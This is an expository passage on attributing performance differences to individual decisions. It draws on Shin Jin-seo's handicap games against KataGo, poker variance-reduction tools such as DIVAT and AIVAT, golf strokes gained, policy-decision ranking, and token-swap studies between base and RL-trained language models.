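Published estimates put the handicap at 17 and 18.5 points, so Shin gave up between 12.5 and 14 points in the second game and between 5.5 and 7 in the third. He gave up an average of 10 points in these two wins, but that leaves out the first game, in which he did worst. He resigned that game, presumably after losing at least his whole lead. Counting it as 18 points raises the average to 12.7, and the true figure may be higher.

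In the second game, Shin made about 145 moves, so his net loss averaged less than a tenth of a point per move. Because these figures are net, if Shin lost 20 points through mistakes in the third game and KataGo lost 13.5, the result would be the same as if Shin had lost 6.5 and KataGo had played perfectly.

Three games are also too few to show that the handicap made the match even. A player with a 25% chance in each game would win at least two of the three about 16% of the time.

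### How Shin protected his lead

After the first game, Shin stopped trying to imitate AI and played his own style of Go, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026). In the second game, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that Chinese players call Mi's flying knife. 羊城晚报 reports that he wanted to settle as much of the board as possible early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

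This makes sense in terms of the lemma. During the match, Shin couldn't do much about how many points KataGo gained per middlegame decision on average, but he could reduce the number of those decisions. Neither player was likely to gain much while both followed a sequence they knew. Shin also took advantage of the part of the game in which professionals have learned most from engines.

The 13.5 points probably understate KataGo's advantage in open fighting, because Shin avoided the positions in which he expected to lose most. 羊城晚报 adds that humans have a psychological reason to avoid fights with an engine, because they assume it has already calculated the outcome when it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended. Shin could not avoid fighting altogether. He said afterwards that his opening plan had worked, but that the pressure grew in the middlegame and at one point he thought he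 was losing.

Some of the points that Shin conceded were not errors. Suppose he is ahead and can choose between a simple line that always wins by 10 points and a complicated one that wins by 20 nine times out of ten but otherwise loses by 20. The complicated line averages 16 points, so choosing the simple one gives up 6. He should still choose the simple line if only winning counts, because it never loses.

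A golfer who leads by three strokes on the final hole may play short of a lake. The shot loses a fraction of a stroke against the benchmark but makes winning the tournament more likely. KataGo was in the opposite situation in its games against Shin, since a player who is behind may need a move that loses points on average but gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

The 6.5 and 13.5 points therefore include both real mistakes and points that Shin gave up for safety, which can't be separated using the final scores alone. An analyst could use an engine to record how each move changed the expected score and the win probability. If a move loses points, it is more likely to be a mistake when it also lowers the win probability. Otherwise, it may be a sensible precaution. But the engine's win probability normally assumes engine-strength play to the end, so the analyst couldn't use it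 to tell which complications were too risky for a human.

### Points, win probability and centipawns

tuesdaybornwhale gives a useful measurement of how much a point matters. On an empty board, the blogger's engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of komi and a 44% chance with 6.5. A single point at the start of the game is therefore worth 16 percentage points. The table compares this with two invented decisions later in a game.

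| Decision | Points lost | Win probability lost |
|---|---|---|
| One-point mistake at the start of an even game | 1 | 16 percentage points |
| Eight-point mistake by a player who is 30 points ahead | 8 | almost none |
| One-point mistake on the last valuable move, when half a point ahead | 1 | 100 percentage points |

The eight-point mistake is by far the worst of the three in points, and the other two are equal. In win probability, it hardly matters, and the mistake on the last valuable move is more than six times as bad as the one at the start. Centipawns behave more like points, because further losses still count when a player has a large lead.

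How much win probability a point is worth depends on how close the game is and how much of it is left. A player with a 10% chance of winning can't lose another 15 percentage points, however bad the move. A one-point lead after the last move wins the game, but the same lead at the start may not last, because both players still have many chances to gain or lose points.

By the later stages of a Go game, one side often has a clear lead, so mistakes then lower win probability only slightly. tuesdaybornwhale argues that Shin and colleagues' measure therefore exaggerates the importance of early mistakes relative to late ones. Comparing moves at the same stage of the game in different years is still reasonable, and both Go studies use this comparison to show that openings improved.

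But the same argument weakens the blogger's claim that humans have not improved their play after move 60. If late mistakes barely change the win probability, professionals could have improved by several points per game in the middlegame and endgame with little effect on it. Repeating the analysis with KataGo's score estimates would help settle the question.

Measuring an advantage in points can mislead when the players are not trying to maximise points. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about an early version of KataGo, says that the program is good at handicap games because it pursues a higher score as a secondary goal. Programs trained only to win play these games poorly. When such a program is far ahead, it may give away points because nearly every move wins, and when it is far behind, it may have little basis for choosing between moves that all seem to lose. A breakdown in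 points would record these moves as weaknesses, although some of them make no difference to whether the program wins, which is all it was trained to do.

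## Separating skill from luck and from the evaluator's errors

The local contributions in the golf, chess and Go studies are estimates, and they can be wrong in three ways. Chance can favour one player, a type of decision can occur too rarely to give a reliable average, and the evaluator can score positions incorrectly. More games reduce the first two errors but not the third, because the evaluator makes the same error each time a position recurs.

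Researchers have studied these errors most closely in poker, where luck can hide large differences in skill. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and all players share five more, dealt in three stages: three cards (the flop), one (the turn), and one more (the river). Players bet before the flop and again after each stage. They can fold and lose what they have bet, call by matching the current bet, or raise it. If more than one player is left at the end, the best hand wins the pot. Bet sizes are fixed in limit poker but not in no-limit poker.

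*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling) gives a typical example from two-player limit poker. A player's result has a standard deviation of about \$6 per hand, so estimating the player's average winnings to within 5 cents takes more than 50,000 hands.

Billings and Kan, in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, ran matches between a program that always calls and one that always raises. Neither ever folds, so only the cards decide who wins, and the programs are exactly equal in the long run. Yet over one stretch of 10,000 hands, one of them won an average of 0.25 small bets per hand, where a small bet is the fixed bet in the first two rounds. Most professionals win less than 0.08 small bets per hand.

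### Scoring the bets instead of the result

Billings and Kan found that luck can't be reliably removed by looking at everyone's cards afterwards and checking each decision against the best one. The tool they had used for this since 2001 penalises a player for betting the second-best possible hand whenever the opponent holds the best one, although the player can't know this and should usually bet. It also favours cautious players, who fold doubtful hands early and so have fewer decisions judged against cards they couldn't see.

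Their replacement is DIVAT, Darse Billings's Ignorant Value Assessment Tool. It compares the actual betting in each round with a baseline, which is how two players would bet the same cards if they couldn't see each other's hands and didn't bluff or set traps. DIVAT uses all the cards only to work out how much the difference in betting was worth.

In Billings and Kan's example, Alfred has the ace and king of clubs and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. The table lists Alfred's credit, measured in small bets.

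| Round | Alfred's chance of winning | Baseline | Actual betting | Credit to Alfred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flop | 60% | two bets each | three bets each | +0.207 |
| Flop | 76% | one bet each | two bets each | +0.527 |
| Turn | 91% | Alfred bets, Betty folds | Alfred bets, Betty calls | +0.727 |
| River | 0% | bet, raise, call | bet, raise, call | 0 |

On the flop, each player puts one more bet into the pot than in the baseline. Alfred wins 76.4% of the time, so his share of the two extra bets is 1.527, a gain of 0.527 after subtracting the one he put in. The last card then gives Betty a straight, and Alfred loses 11 small bets on the hand. His decisions still earn a credit of about 1.46 because he bet well and lost to an unlucky card.

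A more careful version of DIVAT also accounts for betting in later rounds, and gives Alfred 1.19. Billings and Kan report a proof that this version is unbiased, meaning its long-run average equals the players' actual average winnings. In five kinds of match, it reduced the variance by a factor of 4.3 to 7.5, which reduces the number of hands needed for a given precision by the same factor.

DIVAT also splits a player's advantage by betting round. The figures below are in small bets per hand, for the player named first.

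| Match | Before the flop | Flop | Turn | River | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 against PsOpti6 | 0.000 | +0.045 | +0.035 | +0.031 | +0.110 |
| Vexbot against PsOpti4 | −0.011 | −0.032 | +0.004 | +0.070 | +0.031 |
| "thecount" against PsOpti1 | −0.080 | +0.074 | +0.013 | +0.004 | +0.011 |

The match between PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 is a useful check because both programs use the same code before the flop. The pre-flop contribution should therefore be zero, and it is.

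Billings and Kan explain that Vexbot, a program that adapts to its opponent, raises too much on the flop to look strong, then profits on the river when PsOpti4 folds to its bluffs. This makes its flop play seem bad, but correcting it might make Vexbot do worse, because the river gain depends on the flop loss.

The human expert "thecount" folded too often before the flop. The total suggests he was slightly better than the program, but he played only 7,030 hands. With DIVAT's standard deviation of 2.1 per hand in this match, the standard error is about 0.025, more than twice the estimated advantage.

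### Corrections that average to zero

DIVAT needs an expert to write down sensible betting rules, whereas White and Bowling's MIVAT needs only a function that assigns a value to each situation, and a program can learn that function from past hands. The result of a hand equals the value at the start plus the changes in value when players act and when cards appear. This holds for any value function, by the same cancellation that proves the performance difference lemma. MIVAT subtracts the changes due to the cards from the result.

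For this to be fair, those changes must average to zero. White and Bowling guarantee it by defining the value before each card as the average of the values after it, weighted by the probability of each card. The correction is then

$$\text{average value over all possible outcomes} - \text{value of the actual outcome}$$

A game with one coin toss shows why the value function doesn't have to be good. Suppose a player wins 10 points after heads and loses 8 after tails, so the true average is +1. The corrected result is the payoff plus the correction.

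| Value function | Value of heads | Value of tails | Corrected result, heads | Corrected result, tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| accurate | 10 | −8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| poor | 4 | 0 | 8 | −6 | 1 |
| backwards | −8 | 10 | 19 | −17 | 1 |

With the poor function, the average value is 2, so the correction is 2 − 4 = −2 after heads and 2 − 0 = +2 after tails. The two corrections cancel whatever values the function assigns, so they don't change the average. An accurate function removes all the noise, and a backwards one adds to it.

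This works only if the analyst fixes the values before seeing the toss. Suppose the analyst instead assigns the values after the toss, giving −50 to whichever side came up and 0 to the other. The average value is −25, so the correction is always +25. The corrected result is 35 after heads and 17 after tails, and a player who averages 1 point appears to average 26.

White and Bowling learned MIVAT's values from 450,000 hands and tested them on 50,000 others. In limit poker games between a program and humans, MIVAT cut the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39. This nearly matches the 2.24 achieved by DIVAT, which, unlike MIVAT, uses hand-written betting rules.

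### AIVAT

Luck in poker comes from the players' own random choices as well as from the cards. A good player has to act unpredictably, for instance by bluffing with a weak hand one time in ten, and it is a matter of chance whether the bluff comes at a good moment. If we know the probabilities with which a program chooses its actions, we can treat each choice like a coin toss. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) extends MIVAT to do this. The method works as follows when we know the program's strategy but not its opponent's.

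1. **Fix a value function.** It estimates the program's expected winnings after each possible card or action.

2. **Average the payoff over the program's possible hands.** The opponent couldn't see the program's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. AIVAT therefore works out the payoff for every hand that the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to hold that hand and bet as it did.

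3. **Correct for each card.** As in the coin example, add the average value over the possible cards and subtract the value of the card that came.

4. **Correct for each of the program's actions.** Suppose it bets 70% of the time and checks (declines to bet) 30% of the time, and the values are 3 after a bet and 1 after a check. The average is 2.4, so the correction is −0.6 after a bet and +1.4 after a check. These average to zero, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. The real calculation again averages over the private hands the program could have held.

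5. **Leave the opponent's actions alone.** Their probabilities are unknown, so there is no way to make a correction that averages to zero.

6. **Add everything up** and average the totals over all the hands played.

How much this helps depends on the value function. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research, Burch and colleagues had a near-perfect function for a program playing against itself, and AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. When the opponent called or raised at random, the function fit less well and the reduction was 75%. In no-limit Texas hold'em, where the values came from a crude simplification of the game, the reduction was about 68%, compared with 18% for MIVAT.

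Burch and colleagues also applied AIVAT to DeepStack, a program that played 44,852 hands of no-limit poker against 33 professionals. DeepStack won an average of 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a forced bet and the range is a 95% confidence interval. The AIVAT estimate was 486 ± 40. They report that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, so reaching the same conclusion takes 44 times fewer hands.

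The correction matters even more for individual opponents. DeepStack lost chips to Martin Sturc at a rate of 515 ± 575, but the AIVAT estimate is a win rate of 70 ± 119. By the AIVAT estimates, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who finished their 3,000 hands, and its lead was statistically significant against 10 of them. In a separate series of 28 short tournaments, DeepStack won 14, and its chance of winning, estimated with AIVAT, was 59% ± 1.8 points.

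AIVAT makes the total more precise but doesn't split it into parts. Its corrections average to zero by design, so they don't show which decisions earned the money. Measuring local contributions requires looking at the changes in value when players act, and those depend on the value function being right.

### How Pluribus lost chips and still won

In 2019, the program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit poker against professionals. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) report a raw loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT estimate is a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm write that AIVAT showed that Pluribus was superhuman.

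The two results don't contradict each other, because +48 is well within the raw result's margin of error. The corrected result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but not by a wide margin. It also depends on knowing the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm didn't have those probabilities and could correct only for the cards. Their estimates ranged from −98 to −22, with standard errors of 75 to 99, which is too imprecise to confirm or refute the +48.

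They mainly wanted to show what happens when an analyst chooses the value function after seeing the data, as in the coin example. They gave every situation in the Pluribus hands its own adjustable value, then had a program adjust these values to minimize the variance. According to the resulting estimates, all 14 players won more than 2 big blinds per hand. Poker players consider 0.1 an immense win rate, and the players can't all win, since one player's gains are another's losses.

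Next, they adjusted the values to make a chosen player look as good or as bad as possible. For every player, they produced overwhelming evidence of both winning and losing from the same hands, with p-values below $10^{-60}$ each time.

Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus result was correct, and they know of no published use of AIVAT that breaks the rule. But the proofs of unbiasedness allow any value function, and readers can easily miss that it must be fixed in advance. The same rule applies to decompositions. If an analyst tries several engines, search depths or ways of capping large evaluations and then reports the most striking breakdown, the usual error bars are no longer valid.

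Kim and Sandholm also suggest giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates are uncertain. In their test, this reduced the standard error from 99 to 75, which means the same precision would take 43% fewer hands. The weighting may introduce a small bias.

### Skill and luck in a single game

AIVAT estimates an average over many hands. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the result of a single run into the effects of the player's actions and the effects of the environment. They treat chance as an imaginary second player, called nature, who picks the next state after each action. Nature's choices have advantages just as a player's do:

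$$B^{\pi}(s,a,s')=V^{\pi}(s')-\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi}(\text{next state})\mid s,a\right]$$

This is the value of the state that followed, minus the average value of the states that could have followed. Leaving out discounting, the total reward $G$ in one run is exactly

$$G=V^{\pi}(s_1)+\sum_h A^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\sum_h B^{\pi}(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})$$

The advantages $A^{\pi}$ are skill and the terms $B^{\pi}$ are luck. If someone wins a lottery, their choice of numbers has an advantage of zero, because any other numbers had the same expected prize. The prize minus its expected value is luck. Over many runs the luck terms average to zero, which leaves the performance difference lemma.

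The formula needs the true values of the policy $\pi$. In the coin example, heads is 9 points better than average, but the poor value function records only 2 points of luck, so the other 7 look like skill. This error cancels over many tosses, but an analyst studying a single game can't rely on that.

Pan and Schölkopf used the split to train programs on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The programs learned partly from runs by older versions of themselves, whose actions and luck can distort the value estimates. One method made no correction for this, another subtracted the skill terms, and a third subtracted both skill and luck. In games without randomness, the two corrected methods did about equally well and clearly beat the uncorrected one. In games with randomness, subtracting both worked best, followed by subtracting only skill. This is good evidence that modelling luck separately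 helps training. The experiments didn't test whether the individual skill terms were accurate, and in the random games the method also had to learn the environment's probabilities.

"Luck" can also mean the share of the variation in results that the order of the deck alone explains. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, measured this share for professionals playing against DeepStack, and for most players it was between 0% and 2%. The measure averages over everything the players might do with the cards, so it leaves out interactions between cards and betting. For example, a king on the river matters much more in a large pot than in a small one. The share can therefore be small even though luck corrections work well in poker.

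One example is rock-paper-scissors against a machine that chooses at random. If the player also chooses at random, the machine's choice alone explains none of the variation in the result, even though the game is pure chance from the player's side. So a claim that a game is "98% skill" is meaningless without a definition of luck.

### Components too small to see

Even with a perfect evaluator, a small contribution can be impossible to distinguish from noise. Brill and Wyner (2025), in *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise*, tested this with strokes gained in golf. They used 553 golfer-seasons from 2015 and 2017, counting a player who appeared in both years twice.

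A player's average over a season is partly skill and partly luck, so Brill and Wyner pull each average towards the mean of all players. This method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates from the data how much real skill varies. With the overall mean close to zero, the estimate of a player's skill is

$$\hat{\mu}=w\,\bar{X},\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/N}$$

Here $\bar{X}$ is the player's average per hole, $N$ the number of holes, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the player's results from hole to hole and $\tau^2$ the variance of true skill between players. Dustin Johnson's driving average for 2017 hardly changes, from 0.108 strokes gained per hole to 0.107. Rickie Fowler had the highest putting estimate that year, but his average of 0.045 over a similar number of holes shrinks to 0.031.

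They then tested which players differed from the average, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%.

| Skill | Players who stand out, of 553 | Gap between the 95th and 5th percentiles, strokes per hole | Gap over a 72-hole tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 259 | 0.115 | 8.3 |
| Approach shots | 72 | 0.081 | 5.9 |
| Putting | 3 | 0.043 | 3.1 |

The paper's title claims a little more than these numbers support. A gap of 3.1 strokes can easily decide a tournament, and the true gap is probably larger because the estimates are shrunk towards the mean. Using these shrunken estimates also makes the test conservative. Fowler's test statistic is about 17% smaller than an ordinary one would be. Putting skill clearly varies between players, but one season is rarely enough to identify the better putters.

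Broadie's estimate that putting gave Tiger Woods an advantage of 0.70 strokes per round is more reliable, because it covers several seasons and at least 120 rounds. Results from a single round are much less reliable. Rendleman (2025), in *Shotmaking on the PGA TOUR*, treated each round as four contests, one for each type of shot. Winning any of them took substantial luck, and winning at putting, approach shots or short shots took much more luck than winning at driving.

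This is a problem for any fine decomposition. Suppose an advantage comes equally from 20 types of decision, with independent noise of equal size in each. Each type then contributes a twentieth of the advantage, but its noise is only $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times smaller than the total noise, so detecting one type's contribution takes 20 times as many games as detecting the total. If 1,000 games are just enough to show that one player is better overall, it takes 20,000 to show that the player is better at one particular type of decision.

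An analyst who picks out the largest of 20 noisy contributions will tend to overestimate it, since it is probably largest partly by luck. Shrinking the estimates helps, but they then no longer add up to the observed total, because noisy estimates shrink more than precise ones. The analyst can either report the difference as unexplained or merge small types until their contributions are larger than their errors.

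### An engine that judges its own moves

Suppose an engine rates move A 2 points better than move B, when A is actually 1 point worse. The engine plays A and a human plays B. If the same engine scores the game, it records a 2-point gain for its own move instead of a 1-point loss. Scoring more games this way would shrink the error bar but would not correct the mistake.

The missing 3 points appear later, when the engine corrects its overestimate of its position, and the decomposition attributes them to whatever was happening at that point. A bad middlegame decision can therefore look like a good one followed by a poor endgame.

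An engine is more likely to have overrated the moves it plays than the moves it rejects. It plays the move with the highest estimated value, and a move can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the engine overrates it.

Billings and Kan argue that even a "crooked measuring stick" can compare two lengths. When they made DIVAT's baseline much looser or tighter about folding on the turn, the estimated advantage of "thecount" ranged only from 0.0105 to 0.0134 small bets per hand. But DIVAT applies the same simple rules to both players, and neither player uses those rules to choose its bets. When an engine scores both its own play and a human's, its errors favour its own choices, so they don't cancel in the comparison.

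There are three main remedies.

**Exact solvers** have no evaluation error but cover very few decisions. They are still useful for measuring how wrong an engine is, as tests of KataGo on Go endgames showed. In poker, a single bet is hard to grade even with a solver, because a sound strategy mixes several actions and whether one of them is good depends on how often the player chooses the others.

Stronger search helps when it reaches positions that are easier to judge. Billings and Kan write that backgammon players treat roll-outs with a strong program as definitive. In a roll-out, the program plays the position to the end many times and averages the results. But a longer search with the same network can repeat a misjudgement deeper in the tree, as KataGo did in its failed endgames. Agreement between a quick search and a long one is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

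An independent engine can expose errors that another engine can't detect in its own play. If the two evaluate a type of decision differently, the size of the difference roughly indicates the uncertainty in that type's contribution. Agreement is less informative, because engines trained in similar ways may make the same errors.

Analysts can also check an evaluator against real results, one type of decision at a time. If its values are right for the players involved, they should not rise or fall on average after a given type of position, once analysts subtract the gains and losses from later decisions. A consistent fall after positions with ring-shaped groups, for instance, would suggest that the evaluator overrates them. The check works best in games between strong engines, because an evaluator that assumes perfect play will also seem too optimistic when a weaker player takes over.

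For most games, a sensible evaluator is a strong engine that didn't play in the match, with its settings fixed in advance and its accuracy tested on positions a solver can handle. If the engine's typical error on a type of decision is 0.3 points and the measured contribution is 0.2, the sign of that contribution is unknown, however many games were analyzed.

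## Swapping decisions between a strong and a weak policy

Swap experiments measure how a set of decisions affects the outcome. A researcher replaces some of one policy's choices with another policy's, runs the task to the end many times, and records how the average result changes. Because no evaluator, such as an engine, grades the decisions, grading errors can't distort the result. The drawback is that each set of decisions needs its own runs.

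The hybrid players in the proof of the performance difference lemma are a special case, in which one policy makes the first few decisions and the other makes the rest. Swap experiments can replace any set of decisions, such as all those in one kind of state. (Activation patching makes similar swaps inside a network, between its internal signals.)

### Adding strong decisions and removing them

A sufficiency test adds some of the strong policy's decisions to the weak policy and measures how much of the gap closes. A necessity test removes decisions from the strong policy and measures how much worse it does. The two tests can give very different results for the same decision. In the four-group Go position, when only winning counts, adding either strong choice to the coin-tosser raises its win rate by 25 percentage points, but removing either from the strong player lowers its win rate by 50.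 The two gains sum to 50 points and the two losses to 100, so neither sum matches the 75-point gap between the players.

A test in one direction can also miss a decision completely. Suppose a strong policy checks its answer twice, and either check would catch the mistake that the weak policy makes. Adding one check to the weak policy closes the whole gap, but removing one from the strong policy changes nothing. The reverse happens with a combination lock that has many steps, where one wrong step ruins the strong policy's attempt but one extra correct step only doubles a guessing policy's tiny chance of success.

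### Ranking decisions against a default action

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) introduced a way to rank a trained policy's decisions by importance. They suspected that only a few of these decisions achieve more than a simple default, such as repeating the previous action. Their method comes from software testing, where programmers run a program on many tests and record which lines each test executes. A line that runs mostly in failed tests is a likely location for the bug.

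To apply this to a policy, Pouget and colleagues ran it thousands of times. Whenever the policy reached a new state, there was a fixed chance (20% in most tasks) that the default action would replace the policy's choice in that state for the rest of the run. They counted a run as a success if its reward exceeded a chosen threshold. A state is important if runs tend to succeed when the policy makes its own choice there and fail when the default action replaces it.

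They combined four scoring formulas from software testing. One of them, Tarantula, amounts to

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{p_s}{p_s+q_s}$$

where $p_s$ is the share of successful runs in which the policy made its own choice in state $s$, and $q_s$ is the same share for failed runs. If the policy made its own choice in 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, the score is 0.8. A state that makes no difference scores 0.5.

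These scores are only correlations, so Pouget and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked states were enough to recover the original policy's performance. Their pruned policies keep the original choices in those states and use the default action everywhere else. The table gives the smallest shares that restored 90% of the original performance. CartPole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the other tasks are Atari video games.

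| Task | Share of states, ranked by importance | Share of steps that use the original policy | Share of states, ranked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 100% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 79% |
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 65% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 99% | 100% |

In Pong, the policy's own choices matter in only about a fifth of the states, but in Riverraid they matter in nearly all of them. The share of states can be misleading because a policy visits some states much more often than others. In Demon Attack, the pruned policy keeps the original choices in 20% of the states, but these states account for 98% of its steps. The default action could replace the policy's choices in most of the steps in only a few tasks, such as CartPole and Pong.

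The figures also depend on the default action. When Pouget and colleagues used a random action instead of repeating the last one, Pong needed 40% of the states and 96% of the steps, and Riverraid never got back to 90%. The difference for Pong is large, though they describe the random-action results overall as similar or slightly worse.

The published shares are probably somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever of the four formulas worked best at each point. In six of the 23 Atari games, no pruned policy reached 90%. This was partly because the pruned policies kept entering states that the ranking runs had never visited, and in those states they always used the default action.

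### Important decisions that both policies get right

As in the combination lock example, a critical decision contributes nothing to the gap if both policies get it right. Ranking decisions by comparing them with a default action therefore doesn't show where the gap comes from.

For two policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the distinction is easy to write down. Let $\sigma$ be the strong policy, $d$ the default action and $b$ the weak policy's action. The importance of the decision in state $s$ is

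$$Q^{\sigma}(s,\sigma(s))-Q^{\sigma}(s,d)$$

and the quantity that matters for the gap, in the loss form of the lemma, is

$$Q^{\sigma}(s,\sigma(s))-Q^{\sigma}(s,b)$$

The second expression is zero wherever the policies agree. To get a state's contribution to the gap, we also weight the expression by how often the weak policy visits that state.

Pouget and colleagues found a real example in CartPole, where they compared a policy that earned the full reward of 200 with one that earned 97 because they had stopped its training early. The two policies chose the same action 80% of the time in the top 10% of states by importance, compared with about 64% over all states. They suggest that policies learn the most important decisions first, so most of the difference between a good policy and a mediocre one is in lower-ranked states.

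This is plausible, but agreement rates don't measure how much each disagreement reduces performance. If every state counts equally, the policies disagree in 20% of the top tenth of states and about 38% of the rest, so about 17 times as many disagreements fall outside the top tenth. The top tenth could still account for half the gap if each disagreement there reduced performance 17 times as much, which is possible when the pole is about to fall.

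Using the weak policy as the default action could turn a ranking by importance into a ranking by contribution. Pouget and colleagues note that the default can be a complete policy, though their experiments use only simple actions.

### Decisions that matter together

*Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) replaces the correlations with a direct estimate of cause and effect. It changes one decision at a time and uses the policy for all the others. The score is the expected reward with the policy's action minus the average reward with a random action in its place. In 20 small grid worlds where the policy has to reach a goal without falling into lava, the method did about as well as the fault-finding scores, so its main attraction is that its score has a clear meaning.

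Changing one decision at a time misses decisions that matter only in combination, like the two checks that catch the same mistake. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) therefore ranked groups of states. They ran policies that took the default action in random sets of states, and looked for states that often appeared together in the sets that affected reward most. They then restored the policy's original actions one group at a time.

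In the Atari game Krull, restoring groups of states worked better than restoring the states that ranked highest individually. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull matter little individually but a lot together. This evidence is indirect because they didn't measure the interaction. In other games, ranking single states often worked better.

### Swapping tokens between language models

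A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many recent models start as a base model, which has learned to predict text, and are then trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This gives researchers a weak policy (the base model) and a strong policy (the trained model) with the same vocabulary.

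Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, used such pairs to find out which tokens account for the improvement. To find where two models differ, they computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their probabilities for the next token. If one model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the other gives it $q(v)$, and $m(v)$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)}$$

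The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and $\ln 2\approx0.69$ if they have no possible token in common. Suppose the base model continues with "So" 90% of the time and "Wait" 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.01 if the trained model's probabilities are 80% and 20%, and 0.37 if they are 10% and 90%.

Under the switching rule, one model writes the response, but wherever the divergence exceeds a threshold, the other model supplies the next token. The first model then continues from the new text. For the main models, the thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

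In the forward direction, the base model generates the text and the trained model makes some of the decisions, which tests sufficiency. The reverse direction swaps these roles to test necessity. Meng and colleagues ran both tests with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained with SimpleRL, which kept it close to the base model. The other was trained with DAPO, which allowed larger changes and produced a stronger model. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems a year.

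| Test | Trained model | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | forward | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | reverse | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | forward | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | reverse | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | forward | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
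| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | reverse | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | forward | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | reverse | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

(The counts leave out switches where both models chose the same token. In the forward test with DAPO on AIME 2024, the rule switched at 11.9% of positions and changed 7.8% of the tokens.)

On AIME 2024, switching about 8% of the base model's tokens to the DAPO model's choices was enough to raise it to the DAPO model's level, and switching about 10% of the DAPO model's tokens back to the base model's choices erased the improvement. At these points, the trained models rarely favoured tokens that the base model ranked low. Where the models differed most, over 80% of the DAPO model's top-ranked tokens were already among the base model's top three.

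The swap experiments use older open models, first Qwen2.5 and later Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, none of which is superhuman. The method needs the next-token probabilities of both a trained model and its base, which outsiders usually can't get for the leading commercial models, so it is unclear whether the improvement would be as concentrated in the strongest models of 2026.

### Why some of the recovery is automatic

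The recovery is less surprising than the 8% figure suggests. The switching rule compares both models at every token and, in the forward mixture, uses the trained model wherever they differ by more than the threshold. With a threshold of zero, the forward mixture would be the trained model and the reverse mixture would be the base model. With a low threshold, each mixture should be close to the model it switches to, and so should perform like it.

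Meng and colleagues prove a bound on this closeness, which is simplest for a version of the rule that uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a related measure. If $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{strong}}$ give the probabilities of whole responses, $\varepsilon$ is the threshold and $N_0$ is the number of tokens at which no switch occurs, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{strong}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

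With a threshold of 0.08 and about 3,100 such tokens, roughly as in the DAPO test, the limit is about 250, which is too large to guarantee anything. The mixture can be much closer to the trained model than this limit suggests, because the divergence between the two models is far below the threshold at most positions.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran a test whose design guarantees the recovery. Both models always chose their most likely token, and wherever these tokens differed, the trained model's replaced the base model's. This changed only 1% to 4% of the tokens and reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The match is exact because the procedure always outputs the trained model's most likely token, and so produces the same responses as the trained model.

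These experiments do establish that the two models rarely differ much. This result wasn't inevitable, since Meng and colleagues found larger differences at many more positions when they looked at a model trained to imitate written solutions.

A better test chooses the positions without using the trained model. Akgül and colleagues chose them by the base model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Wherever the entropy was above a threshold, the trained model supplied the next token. This changed who supplied the token at only 1.2% to 8.3% of positions, yet it matched the trained model's accuracy for one of four pairs of base and trained models, came close for another, and clearly improved on the base model for the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where substituting a token is useful, though the substitute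 still has to come from the trained model.

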